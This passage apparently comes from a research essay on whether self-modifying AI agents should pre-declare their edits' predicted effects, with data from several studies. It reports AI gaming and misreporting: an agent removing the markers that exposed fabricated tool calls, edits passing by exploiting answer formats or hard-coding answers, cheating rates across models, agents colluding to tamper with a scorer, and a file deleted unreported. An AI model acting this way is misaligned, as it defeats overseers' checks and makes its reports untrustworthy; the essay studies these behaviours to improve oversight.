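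Studies of compulsory registration reduce these problems. When a journal or regulator requires registration, careless researchers have to register too, so a comparison of results before and after the rule no longer depends on who volunteers. Brodeur and colleagues cite two such studies. Fang and Humphreys found no change in the pattern of p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favor their sponsors. These studies are especially relevant to agents because the proposal for agents is also a requirement, but other changes made at the same time as the rule can still distort the results.

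Another option is to compare preregistered and unregistered studies within the same paper, as Toth and colleagues did for part of their sample. The same researchers then run both kinds of study, although they may preregister only the studies they feel surest about. Trying to replicate both kinds would measure reliability better than counting positive results.

Lakens, in *Why I don't expect to be convinced by evidence*, doubts that data will ever settle the question. He suggests that a proper experiment would randomly assign half of all scientists to preregister everything for fifty years, then compare how well the two groups' theories had fared. Even this could fail, because the other half would know about preregistration and might change their behavior to compete, for example by running very large studies with unreliable measures and small flaws that consistently produce impressive p-values.

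Most of these obstacles do not apply to agents. Researchers can start many copies of a self-improvement loop from the same agent, require declarations in a random half of them, and compare the final agents on held-out tasks. The researchers do not have to tell either group about the other, and the experiment would not take decades.

### Whether the timing of a prediction matters

Lakens expects no conclusive data, so he defends preregistration with a logical argument. Scientists who want to make statistical claims that are seldom wrong have to control how often their tests err. If they also want to be able to check each other's claims, they need to see which claims came from tests with controlled error rates, and preregistration is one way to show this. Hullman had suggested that the disagreement was partly about how much transparency scientists owe one another and how much they should trust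 each other. Lakens (2024) replied that this also belongs to the philosophy of science, since trust is a core topic in the study of how communities acquire knowledge. On this view, a person who is content to trust scientists can consistently reject preregistration.

Other critics deny that the timing of a prediction matters. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a good theory determines which comparisons a researcher needs to make, and that preregistering a prediction does not improve a poor theory. Mark Rubin, in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), adds that readers can judge the quality of a theoretical argument from the paper itself, even if they are misled about when the researcher thought of it.

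The strength of evidence depends on how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false, not on when the claim was made. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it, and physicists still count it as strong evidence for the theory. The theory gave Einstein no freedom to adjust the answer to fit the orbit.

Most theories, and most explanations of an agent's edits, leave far more freedom. In the earlier example of four tasks that newly pass by luck, the agent finds a pattern about 5% of the time if it named one feature in advance, and 65% of the time if it searches through 20. Even if a real repair always produced such a pattern, finding it would multiply the odds in favor of the explanation by at most 1/0.05 = 20 with one named feature and 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 with a search. The final report could be identical in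 both cases. Rubin's careful reader might reject a far-fetched explanation, but "it repairs date handling" sounds just as plausible whether or not the agent searched for it. A dated declaration lets the reader tell the two cases apart, which is Lakens's point when he says that preregistration allows others to judge how severe a test was.

The critics' point also applies to deciding whether to keep an edit. The aim is a change that works, and whether an edit such as a retry function works does not depend on what the agent predicted. If the edited agent does better on enough fresh tasks, a wrong or missing prediction is no reason to revert the edit. The agent could not have fitted the edit to fresh tasks, so they provide a severe test even without preregistration.

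Lakens's point applies when fresh tasks are scarce or the agent can influence which measure counts, because the reported score then doesn't show how easy it was to obtain. It also applies to the agent's explanations, much as it does to a scientist's theory, because a false explanation can mislead later edits even if the edit it describes was good.

Lakens mentions livestreaming and recording all research as another way to make it open to checking. He considers this too cumbersome for scientists, but a harness can easily log every command an agent runs. A complete log would show how many measures the agent examined before it chose one, but not which measure it would have chosen if the scores had been different. Someone would also have to find the relevant choices among everything else the agent did, which the auditing model in Luo and colleagues' tests often failed to do even with the logs.

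## How well agents predict the effects of their own changes

A failed prediction counts against an edit only if agents usually predict the effects of good edits correctly. Premise 4 is that they do. This can now be checked because several self-improving systems have recorded predictions about named tasks.

Precision and recall measure how good such predictions are. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent predicted. Suppose the agent with the retry function fails 30 of its 50 tasks and predicts that the function will fix tasks 7, 19 and 31. On the next run, tasks 2, 7, 31 and 40 newly pass. Two of the three predictions came true, so precision is 67%. The agent predicted two of the four fixes, so recall is 50%. If it had listed all 30 failing tasks, its recall would have been 100% but its precision only 13%.

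### Fixes and regressions over nine rounds

Lin and colleagues calculated both figures for the manifests in Agentic Harness Engineering by comparing nine rounds of predictions with the results that followed.

| | Agent's list | Random choice from all 89 tasks | Random choice from tasks that could change (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes, precision | 33.7% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Fixes, recall | 51.4% | 10.6% | 31% |
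| Regressions, precision | 11.8% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Regressions, recall | 11.1% | 5.4% | 8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent is about five times better than chance at predicting fixes, but only about twice as good at predicting regressions. But their baseline is easy to beat because it picks from all 89 tasks, most of which already pass and so cannot be fixed. An agent that knew which tasks were failing, but nothing about its edit, would do much better than 6.5%. The last column gives estimates of chance that account for this, assuming that about 30 tasks could be fixed in a typical round and about 60 could break. By that standard, the agent's predictions of fixes are less than twice as good as chance.

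There is little evidence that the agent can predict regressions better than chance. Over the nine rounds it predicted 43 regressions, of which five happened, and it missed another 40. If it had picked 43 times at random from all the tasks, it would have been right 2.4 times on average, and five or more times in about 10% of cases. If it had picked only from the 60 or so tasks that could break, it would have been right five or more times in about 30% of cases.

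This weakness matters because regressions were almost as common as fixes. The baselines imply that about six tasks newly passed and five newly failed in an average round. The whole improvement, from 69.7% to 77.0%, came from this small difference. Similarly, Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analyzed the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs and found that a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks on which parent and child could be compared. Some of these changes are luck, since a task that the agent solves half the time can pass in one round and fail in the next. No agent could predict those changes, so perfect recall is impossible.

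The formula given earlier for premise 4 shows how much a missed prediction should count. Suppose that half of the agent's diagnoses are right, and that a failing task has a 19% chance of newly passing even when the diagnosis is wrong. For overall precision to be 33.7%, a predicted fix must then appear about 48% of the time when the diagnosis is right. One miss multiplies the odds in favor of the diagnosis by (1 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.64, which is weak evidence against it. Four misses would multiply the odds by about 0.17 if the tasks were independent, so several misses together are worth taking seriously. The same calculation for regressions gives 0.92 per miss, which is almost no evidence.

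The averages also combine rounds in which almost none of the predicted fixes appeared with rounds in which almost all did. In the eighth round, all six of the predicted fixes that Lin and colleagues name came true. They chose that round as a case study because it had the best score, so it makes the agent's predictions look more accurate than they usually were.

One of those six tasks shows how a prediction can miss even when the diagnosis is correct. The working agent had to set up a web server that publishes a page from a code repository. It got the server working, then deleted the page and emptied the repository to tidy up for grading. Before the fifth round, the editing agent correctly identified this habit, added the rule and guard described earlier, and predicted that they would fix four tasks. Three recovered fully, but the web server task recovered only in part. The editing agent listed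 it again in the next manifest, yet the working agent still failed both attempts in the seventh round because it was using the guard's override for intentional deletions. After the editing agent removed the override for finished work, the working agent passed both attempts. A loop that discarded every edit after a missed prediction would have removed the guard two steps before it worked.

### A declaration marked "confirmed"

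The C++ declaration from TRIAGE, described earlier, has the opposite problem. Its verdict was "confirmed" although most of the recorded predictions failed. The editing agent had added a rule against changing test files, because such changes clashed with the grader's own, and predicted that the rule would fix 16 tasks and might break two. The score then rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. Yang and colleagues report that the next round's evaluation listed one predicted fix as confirmed and four as missed, with no unexpected regressions. They describe this as the typical case.

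These counts are hard to reconcile with the score. One confirmed fix and four misses account for only five of the 16 predictions, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the other 11. The agent solved two of the 20 tasks before the edit, and its score of 62.5% afterwards is equivalent to 12.5 tasks. Only two of the 18 failing tasks were missing from the list of 16, so at least eight of the newly solved tasks must have been on it. The evaluation therefore undercounted the successes and made the agent's predictions look much less accurate than they were.

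The agent's list of two at-risk tasks is also less informative than it looks. Only a passing task can regress, and only two tasks were passing. If the agent listed those two, it named every task that could regress.

The verdict establishes only that the score rose after the edit, which the score already showed, and not that the declared reason was right. According to the declaration, the agent's repair to the program itself matched the reference solution exactly in all 16 cases. If so, removing the clash over test files should have brought the score close to 90%. It reached 62.5%, so either the claim was too strong or the agent wrote worse repairs on the second attempt. The next round showed that many of the remaining failures came from code that did not compile or that the agent had not tested. A verdict of "partly right" would have pointed directly to these problems.

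The edit was still a good one. After a second edit, which reminded the agent to build the program and run the failing test before submitting, the harness solved 87.1% of the held-out C++ tasks, up from 12.9%. Yang and colleagues caution that part of this gain came from adapting the harness to the grader, because editing a test file would not ruin a repair under a different grading procedure. In the third round, the editing agent extended its successful rule to another kind of file. The score did not improve, and the loop kept the second version.

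### Whether the agent finds the cause

An agent's predictions about tasks depend on its explanation of why it failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine allows an unusually clean test of such explanations because it usually picks one of the parent agent's failures at random to diagnose. If the diagnosis shapes the edit, the new version should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures.

Rong He found no sign in 145 edits that an edit was more likely to repair the failure that prompted it than other failures. The edits repaired 12 of the failures that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for these failures and 11.6% for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The test had a 96% chance of detecting a true advantage of 10 points. If each edit had come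 with a prediction that it would fix the failure that prompted it, about one prediction in twelve would have been correct.

The result shows that a plausible diagnosis of a failure is a poor reason to expect that failure to disappear, but it doesn't prove that the diagnoses were wrong. The designers had asked for general improvements, and the model that wrote the code never saw the failure. An edit that helps with all failures equally would also show no special effect on the one that prompted it.

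Diagnoses can be better when the editor sees the evidence directly. In one of He's controlled experiments, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had answered wrongly, along with the correct answer. Of the 27 revisions, 52% fixed the question shown, and on average the revisions fixed 27% of the other questions the model had missed. But the revised instructions scored 19 points lower on average, because they broke 31% of the answers that had been correct. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, for example because the model ran out of space or no longer gave its answer in the required format. A declaration listing only predicted fixes would have looked good for many of these harmful edits.

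The editors' explanations were sometimes wrong. Rong He planted a bad rule in the instructions, telling the model to write counts in words, so that it answered "five" where the grader wanted "5". In six of 12 cases, the editor concluded that the model had failed to follow the rule when it had followed it. None of the 12 revisions removed the rule's effect. Another planted rule made the model round its arithmetic to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the editor noticed the unwanted rounding, and all five of those revisions corrected the model's answer. In this simple setting, a failed prediction would have been informative, because revisions fixed the fault when the diagnosis was right but not when it was wrong.

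Yang and colleagues also changed the test environment so that the obvious command failed with an error message that gave the remedy. General good practice was not enough to get past the error. TRIAGE never added the remedy to the harness, and instead added its usual advice about checking one's work. Held-out scores fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in one condition and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another, both within the noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that their loop is good at recognizing familiar mistakes, but they found no evidence that it discovers new facts about its environment.

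### Meeting a goal without raising the score

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes sets a goal for an edit in advance, so the edit can be judged by its own measure of success. The goal may be to prevent empty answers if enough of the parent agent's answers are empty, or to avoid overfilling the context window if the parent has done so.

Every new version with such a goal that worked and went on to a fuller test reduced the problem it was meant to reduce. This result leaves out the attempts that failed. Only 18% of attempts with the text-length goal produced a version that reached the fuller test, compared with 40% of attempts without that goal. Counting all attempts, Rong He found that setting a goal raised the chance of producing a working version that reduced the problem. The increase was 10 percentage points for empty answers and 3 for text length, but either difference could be due to chance.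 A loop that scores only the declarations of surviving edits would also leave out failed attempts, so its results would be misleading in the same way.

Meeting the goal also did little to raise the overall score. Edits with an assigned goal raised it by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on the system's own diagnoses. An agent that chooses its own measure of success could similarly achieve the effects it declared many times while hardly improving.

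### Trying a draft first

If reading old records leads to poor diagnoses, an agent can run experiments instead. *VERSE* includes a small study of this, in which one Qwen model edited another's harness over six rounds. In some versions the editor could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes, and in some it could try a draft on a training task before submitting it. The scores come from 108 held-out bug reports.

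| Version | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 33.95% |
| Editor is fixed and cannot test drafts | 39.20% |
| Editor rewrites itself but cannot test drafts | 31.79% |
| Editor is fixed and can test drafts | 39.81% |
| Editor rewrites itself and can test drafts | 41.05% |

When the editor rewrote itself without testing drafts, none of its harnesses beat the original on the validation tasks, so the procedure returned the original. The 31.79% result is therefore a second measurement of the original harness. *VERSE* attributes the failure to untested lessons that the editor wrote into its own instructions, which is the danger of false explanations described earlier.

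The study ran each version only once. Two measurements of the same harness differed by about 2 points, so the 1.2-point lead in the last row could easily be noise. The study gives stronger evidence that self-rewriting can go wrong without tests than that it helps much once tests are available.

*VERSE* also gives a mathematical reason for running tests. Suppose a tool call failed either because it timed out or because its arguments were wrong, and each cause calls for a different repair. Let *λ* be the prior probability of the first cause. Let *β* measure how much the existing evidence looks the same under both causes, from 0 if it settles the matter to 1 if it is equally likely either way. However cleverly an agent rereads that evidence, its chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

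*λ*(1 − *λ*)*β*².

With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.9, this is about 20%. Each new test has its own overlap, *ρ*, and after several tests the lowest achievable error is at most half the product of *β* and all the *ρ* values. Three tests with *ρ* = 0.5 would bring it below 6%. In practice, the error rate of diagnoses made by reading can be much higher than the theoretical minimum. When *VERSE* inserted a faulty step into a record, a language model named that step or a neighboring one only 57.3% of the time.

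In *VERSE*'s logs, few draft edits fixed the tasks they were aimed at, even with testing available. The full system counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice, because one pass could be luck. Lessons from these trials may improve the agent's predictions about other tasks, although the trial results themselves are not predictions.

### Forecasting before the test

Predictions could also help before the test, by exposing bad drafts. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built a forecaster into Hyperagents, where a meta agent rewrites the program. The forecaster is a separate program that prompts a language model. On coding tasks, each turn works as follows:

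1. The system picks a parent, and the parent's meta agent drafts a change to the code.
2. The forecaster reads the draft, the parent's results and the history of earlier changes. For every task it estimates the probability of each of four outcomes: the agent solves the task, submits a wrong answer, submits nothing, or does not finish.
3. The system adds up the chances of success to predict a score, and corrects it for the forecaster's average error so far. If the corrected prediction is below the parent's score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
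4. The forecaster makes a new forecast for any revised draft, and the system records the final forecast.
5. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive, even if the forecast was bad.

Every five turns, the meta agent also rewrites the forecaster, using the record of past forecasts and outcomes. The old and new forecasters then predict the results of the next five changes. The new one replaces the old one only if its forecasts for individual tasks have a lower Brier loss and its predictions of the overall score are no worse after its average error is removed.

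The Brier loss of one forecast is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier loss = Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to an outcome, and *o* is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of success, 20% of a wrong answer and 10% of not finishing. If the agent succeeds, the loss is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If it submits a wrong answer, the loss is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14. A forecast that is certain and right scores 0, and one that is certain and wrong scores 2. A forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probabilities it actually considers correct, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A plain list of predicted fixes lacks this property, because it treats a near-certain fix and a long shot alike.

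The forecasts were modestly better than assigning each of the four outcomes a 25% chance, which would give a loss of 0.75. In one coding example, an update lowered the loss on later changes from 0.617 to 0.595. Across five coding runs, the rewritten forecaster beat the current one in 19 of 28 comparisons, a result that coin flips would match or exceed about 4% of the time.

Much of the accuracy came from knowing how the parent had performed. In runs that combined reviewing papers with designing rewards for a simulated robot, Xie and colleagues compared normal forecasts with forecasts made without seeing the proposed change. Seeing the change reduced the loss by only about 16%. This agrees with the estimate for Agentic Harness Engineering, where knowing which tasks were failing already accounted for much of the agent's apparent skill. The forecasters also became more cautious. One update required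 a concrete reason for any success probability above 70%, and the next raised the estimated risk of unfinished runs.

### What the forecasts added

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times on the Polyglot coding benchmark, for 40 turns each. Their main measure is the best score found so far, averaged over the turns, so it is higher when a system finds good agents early. The median was 30.6% with the forecaster and 21.0% for ordinary Hyperagents. On 166 held-out tasks, the starting agent scored 16.27%. The best agents improved on that by 13.25 points with the forecaster and 5.42 points without it.

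Runs with the forecaster used more than three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, as runs without it. When Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same token budget, the forecaster's advantage on the main measure shrank from 46% to 10.9%. The held-out comparison used the full runs, so part of the forecaster's advantage there may also come from the extra computation.

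Versions with some parts missing were tested to find out what produced the gain. The table gives the share of ten standard tasks that new agents solved, averaged over a run, so it reflects the quality of all the changes, not just the best ones.

| Version | Revises the draft | Tasks solved | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hyperagents | Never | 17.00% | 49 |
| Revision without a forecast | Always | 29.25% | 139 |
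| Revision with a forecast | Always | 36.50% | 208 |
| Full method, forecaster never updated | When the forecast is low | 28.25% | 135 |
| Full method | When the forecast is low | 29.50% | 170 |

Asking the meta agent to reconsider its draft raised the figure by 12.25 points, and adding a forecast raised it by another 7.25. On the main measure, revision without a forecast accounts for a little over half of the full method's advantage over ordinary Hyperagents. Forecasts may also help, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval for each comparison between the full method and another version that revises drafts includes zero. With equal token budgets, the two versions that always revised differed by only about 0.1 points on the main measure.

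Some of the errors the forecaster caught were simple. In one case, a draft left instructions outside the quotation marks in a Python file, so the program could not run. The forecaster gave an 88% chance that no task would be finished, and the meta agent repaired the file. A syntax check would have found the same error with almost no computation.

These experiments measure how efficiently a loop finds better agents, not gaming. The held-out gains make it unlikely that the agents had merely memorized answers, but Xie and colleagues did not compare how often agents exploited the tests with and without forecasts. The meta agent also receives its forecast from another program, whereas a declaration would require it to commit to a prediction of its own.

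### Changes that pay off later

Judging each edit by its prediction could discourage edits whose value appears only later. For example, an agent might reorganize its code to make later tools easier to add, with no effect on the next score. Xie and colleagues mention this possibility in their conclusion and suggest that a future forecaster could look for sequences of changes whose early steps gain little.

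When choosing which agents to modify, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, favors those whose descendants have done well over those with high scores themselves, according to Rong He. This makes sense only if an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its modified versions will do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's history gives some support to this, since its best agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents.

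An agent's own score still helps predict its offspring's scores, so a self-modification loop that ignored it would lose a good deal of information. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, about 65% of a difference in score between two parents carried over to their offspring, on average.

He also simulated the Darwin Gödel Machine with edits that helped or hurt by realistic amounts but had an average effect of zero. The median best score across simulations was 51%, against 50% in the real run. Without the archive, the simulated score was 24% and the real one 23%. The simulations used the variation and noise observed in the same runs, so they show only that such a process could produce these results. But if most of the improvement comes from selecting among varied edits, a rule that removes every edit with a failed prediction could slow progress by reducing the variety. In Agentic Harness Engineering,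 where about two-thirds of predicted fixes did not appear, a strict rule would remove many of the edits.

The harm comes from acting on predictions too strictly, which a loop can avoid while still recording them. Xie and colleagues' system tests and archives every new version regardless of the prediction. An agent that reorganizes its code can also declare that it expects no change in the score and name the later edit that should benefit. Such a declaration is harder to check, and an agent could use it to excuse edits that do nothing, so the loop would have to set a deadline for the promised benefit.

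### The missing comparison

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without declarations while keeping everything else the same, which would be the direct way to measure what declarations do. Lin and colleagues tested the evolved prompt, tools, memory and control code separately, but every version came from a loop that wrote manifests. Their results therefore show that a loop with declarations can improve an agent, but not whether the agent would have improved as much without them.

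Yang and colleagues come closer to claiming an effect. They had three models of very different ability edit the harness of an agent that repairs Go programs and runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The editors included DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself and a small open model. With each editor, the agent's held-out score rose from 18.5% to between 33.3% and 35.6%. The researchers conclude that the loop's structure, including its "falsifiable contract enforcement," matters more than the editor's ability. But all three editors wrote declarations, so the experiment cannot show that the declarations helped. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the declaration format only together with the loop's other parts.

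Xie and colleagues' experiments come closest to a controlled comparison, since they compare revision with and without a forecast. But the comparison changes who predicts and what the prediction is for, and it gives one group more information and computation. A test of declarations would instead have both groups diagnose the failure and make an edit, but require only one group to name the expected effects first. It would also need to count how often each group gamed its tests, because a declaration could reduce gaming without changing the score, or raise the score without changing the amount of gaming.

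## Gaming a measure that was fixed in advance

Premise 5 of the argument is that requiring declarations does not worsen the remaining kind of gaming, in which an agent exploits the declared measure itself. Without a controlled comparison, the best evidence comes from individual cases. One of the clearest is Zhang and colleagues' side experiment on hallucination with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They fixed the measure before the run began, and an agent reached a perfect score without solving the problem.

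### The deleted markers

When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped using its tools and wrote imaginary calls and results instead. In one log it reported six passing tests, although it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues had their loop work on this problem. The harness added special markers to the log with every real tool call, and a separate program searched the model's own text for them. Any markers in that text had to come from the model imitating a tool call.

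On each of three bug reports, an agent earned one point if the program found no imitations, and a second if the model also used tools at every step. The agent's score was its average over the three reports.

Over 150 turns, the best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the log of tool calls and then tried several ways of handling imaginary calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the code that wrote the markers, although the instructions prohibited changing them. The program then had nothing to find, but the underlying problem remained.

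Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agent because agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. But the markers were in code that the agent could edit. Moser and colleagues argue more generally that hiding a gate's code stops an agent from using the code to build an exploit, but the weakness remains, and the agent can learn about it from which edits the gate accepts.

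It is unclear whether the agent meant to defeat the check. Its comment in the new code gives an ordinary engineering reason: "Use structured format instead of text markers." One run on three tasks is also weak evidence of how often this happens. But if the agent had predicted that the program would find no invented tool calls, the prediction would have come true, so naming the measure in advance would not have exposed the edit.

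### An edit that got past the Critic

*HarnessX* treats reward hacking as a risk that designers should expect. A model that edits prompts and code can paste benchmark answers into a prompt, exploit regularities in the answer check's accepted format, or add a component that rewrites every answer to suit the check. The main defense in *HarnessX* is the Critic, which compares each manifest with the records of past runs. The Critic can send an edit back once for revision, then either ranks the candidates or recommends none.

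The Critic let through the edit that introduced the WikiTextFetch tool. The predicted effect in its manifest was better retrieval, and the score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, a net gain of five tasks out of 103. In the next round, the records showed that the tool had repaired retrieval for most of the newly passing tasks, but that a few had passed by exploiting the answer format. A round later, the Planner flagged the problem, and the loop restricted the tool to tasks where a second retrieval method could confirm its output.

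The Critic had little chance of catching the gaming, because it works from records of the harness before the edit, and the gaming appeared only in runs of the edited harness. The declaration didn't help much either, because it was mostly true, and a program that compares task names would count a gamed task as a successful prediction if it was on the list. *HarnessX* concludes that scores alone are not enough to tell gaming from real improvement, so a loop also needs detailed records of how the agent reached its answers.

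A good record of predictions can make a reviewer too lenient. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the same system added a reminder to the harness in five consecutive rounds, and 41 of the 45 task changes it predicted came true. The Critic noticed that all five edits were of the same kind but approved a sixth, because the predictions had been accurate and the loop had recorded no regressions. The share of conversations that followed the rules then fell from 94.7% to 80.7%, because the reminders conflicted with each other. Although this was not gaming, an agent could earn the same leniency by making easy predictions.

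### How often agents cheat

Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its tests. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

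| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are not rates for self-modification, but even a low rate can matter in a loop that makes many edits. If 0.8% of edits gamed the score, independently of one another, a run of 80 edits would have a 47% chance of including at least one that did. At 4.1%, the chance would be 96%. The loop is also more likely to keep an edit that games the score than an ordinary one, because gaming raises the score.

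The evaluation group METR found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. When the prompt did not mention cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some models cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the evaluation's infrastructure. An agent that has to describe its method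 in a declaration might likewise game the measure less often, but in ways that are harder to notice.

### Three hard cases

Whether a declaration exposes gaming depends on what the agent has to declare. It may have to predict only the score, or also explain how the edit should work, or list the edit's side effects. The table compares these requirements for three edits that would all raise the score.

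| What the agent does | Would declaring the score expose it? | Would declaring the mechanism? | Would declaring side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares a five-point gain and gets it by hard-coding answers | No | Yes, if someone tests the mechanism | No |
| Honestly declares that its edit will stop clashes with the grader | No | Yes, as soon as someone reads it | Partly |
| Declares a false purpose | No | Only if the false purpose has consequences that someone can test | Only if someone looks for undeclared changes |

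**Hard-coded answers.** Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 bug reports and declares that its next edit will raise this to 55. The edit recognizes five of the unsolved reports by their titles and submits stored repairs, so the agent scores exactly 55. Requiring it to declare side effects as well would not expose this, because the stored repairs break nothing and the agent could truthfully predict no regressions.

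If an agent declares how its edit is meant to work, a reviewer can check whether it worked that way. For example, if the edit was supposed to make the agent search for every use of a function before changing it, those searches should appear in the records of the five tasks. An agent could add pointless searches to pass this check, so testing on fresh tasks is a better check. A real improvement in searching should help there too, but stored answers will not. By Hu and Tang's formula, with a typical variance of 0.1, the error in a measured gain is about 3 points on 100 fresh tasks and 1.6 points on 400, so it would take several hundred tasks to reliably tell a five-point gain from no gain.

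**Clashes with the grader.** The agent hides nothing in cases like the TRIAGE edit against changing test files. A person who reads the declared mechanism can see immediately that some of the gain will come from adapting to the grader. A program that checks only scores and task names would miss this and confirm the prediction.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score was meant to measure. If it was meant to count correct repairs, the edit makes it more accurate, because correct repairs had been scoring zero. If it was meant to show how much better the agent has become at repairing software, the edit exaggerates the improvement. The edit may also make the agent less useful outside the benchmark, where a software team may want it to update the tests along with the program. If the agent declared this side effect, the designers could decide whether to keep the edit. They should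 avoid punishing the admission itself, because the agent reads the verdicts on its past edits and could describe the next one less candidly.

Suppose the agent that deleted the markers had been required to declare its edit, and had written that it would record tool calls in a structured format to make the logs easier to read. The prediction about the score would have come true, and the new code would have worked as declared. But if the agent's actual purpose was to defeat the check, the declaration would have been misleading about that purpose, even though every statement about the code was true.

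A complete list of side effects would have included the disappearance of the markers. If the agent left this out, a program could detect the omission by making a genuine tool call and checking the log for the markers. But the designers would have to know in advance to check the markers, and in that case the program could protect them without any declaration. For changes the designers did not foresee, someone has to read the code or measure the problem in a way that the edit cannot affect. In this case, a person could read a sample of logs and look for reported tool calls that never happened.

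The agent's own account is weak evidence of its purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably admit this when asked. More than half of the time, they did not describe their cheating as wrong, possibly because some misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A false declaration may therefore be a mistake rather than a lie, and asking the agent will not reliably show which.

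### Whether naming a target makes gaming worse

The obvious objection to declarations is that naming a target might encourage the agent to pursue it at the expense of what the designers want. Brodeur and colleagues raised the same concern, known as Goodhart's law, about compulsory plans in economics.

Moser and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways in which this can happen:

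| Variant | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example in a self-improvement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure includes error, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The loop keeps a useless edit after a lucky test |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Faster runs usually waste fewer commands, until the agent becomes so fast that it stops testing its repairs |
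| Causal | The measure accompanies the goal but does not produce it | Good repairs often come with clear summaries, so an edit improves the summaries and leaves the repairs unchanged |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal manipulates the measure | An edit removes the markers that reveal invented tool calls |

The main reply is that a loop-wide measure is already a target. All four problems can occur in a loop that keeps whatever scores higher, even if the agent declares nothing. The agent that deleted the markers, for example, had not declared anything.

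A mathematical construction by Moser and colleagues shows that an agent's measured score can rise while its true score falls, even without deception. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each edit makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another at all. After five edits it scores five, although it can now solve only five tasks. The agent could correctly predict every newly passing task and that no passing task would fail, because the tasks it can no longer solve were already failing the timed test. The declarations would not cause the decline, but they would not reveal it either. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would reveal the decline.

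The reply is weaker if the loop penalizes wrong predictions. An agent then has an extra reason to get the tasks it named to pass, even though the overall score is the same whichever tasks pass. A loop can reduce this pressure by recording wrong predictions without penalizing them.

The reply fails when the agent picks its own measure, because the declaration then creates a new target, and the agent can choose one that even a useless edit would often meet. If a useful edit meets the declared goal with probability *a* and a useless one with probability *b*, meeting the goal multiplies the odds that the edit is useful by *a*/*b*.

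For the retry function, the agent's declared goal was to pass at least two of three named tasks. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.028, the value calculated earlier for luck alone, success multiplies the odds by about 18. If the agent instead declares that it will submit no empty answers, *a* might be 1 and *b* 0.95, because any text would meet the goal. Success then multiplies the odds by only 1.05. A loop that rewards agents for meeting their declared goals therefore encourages them to choose goals like the second one.

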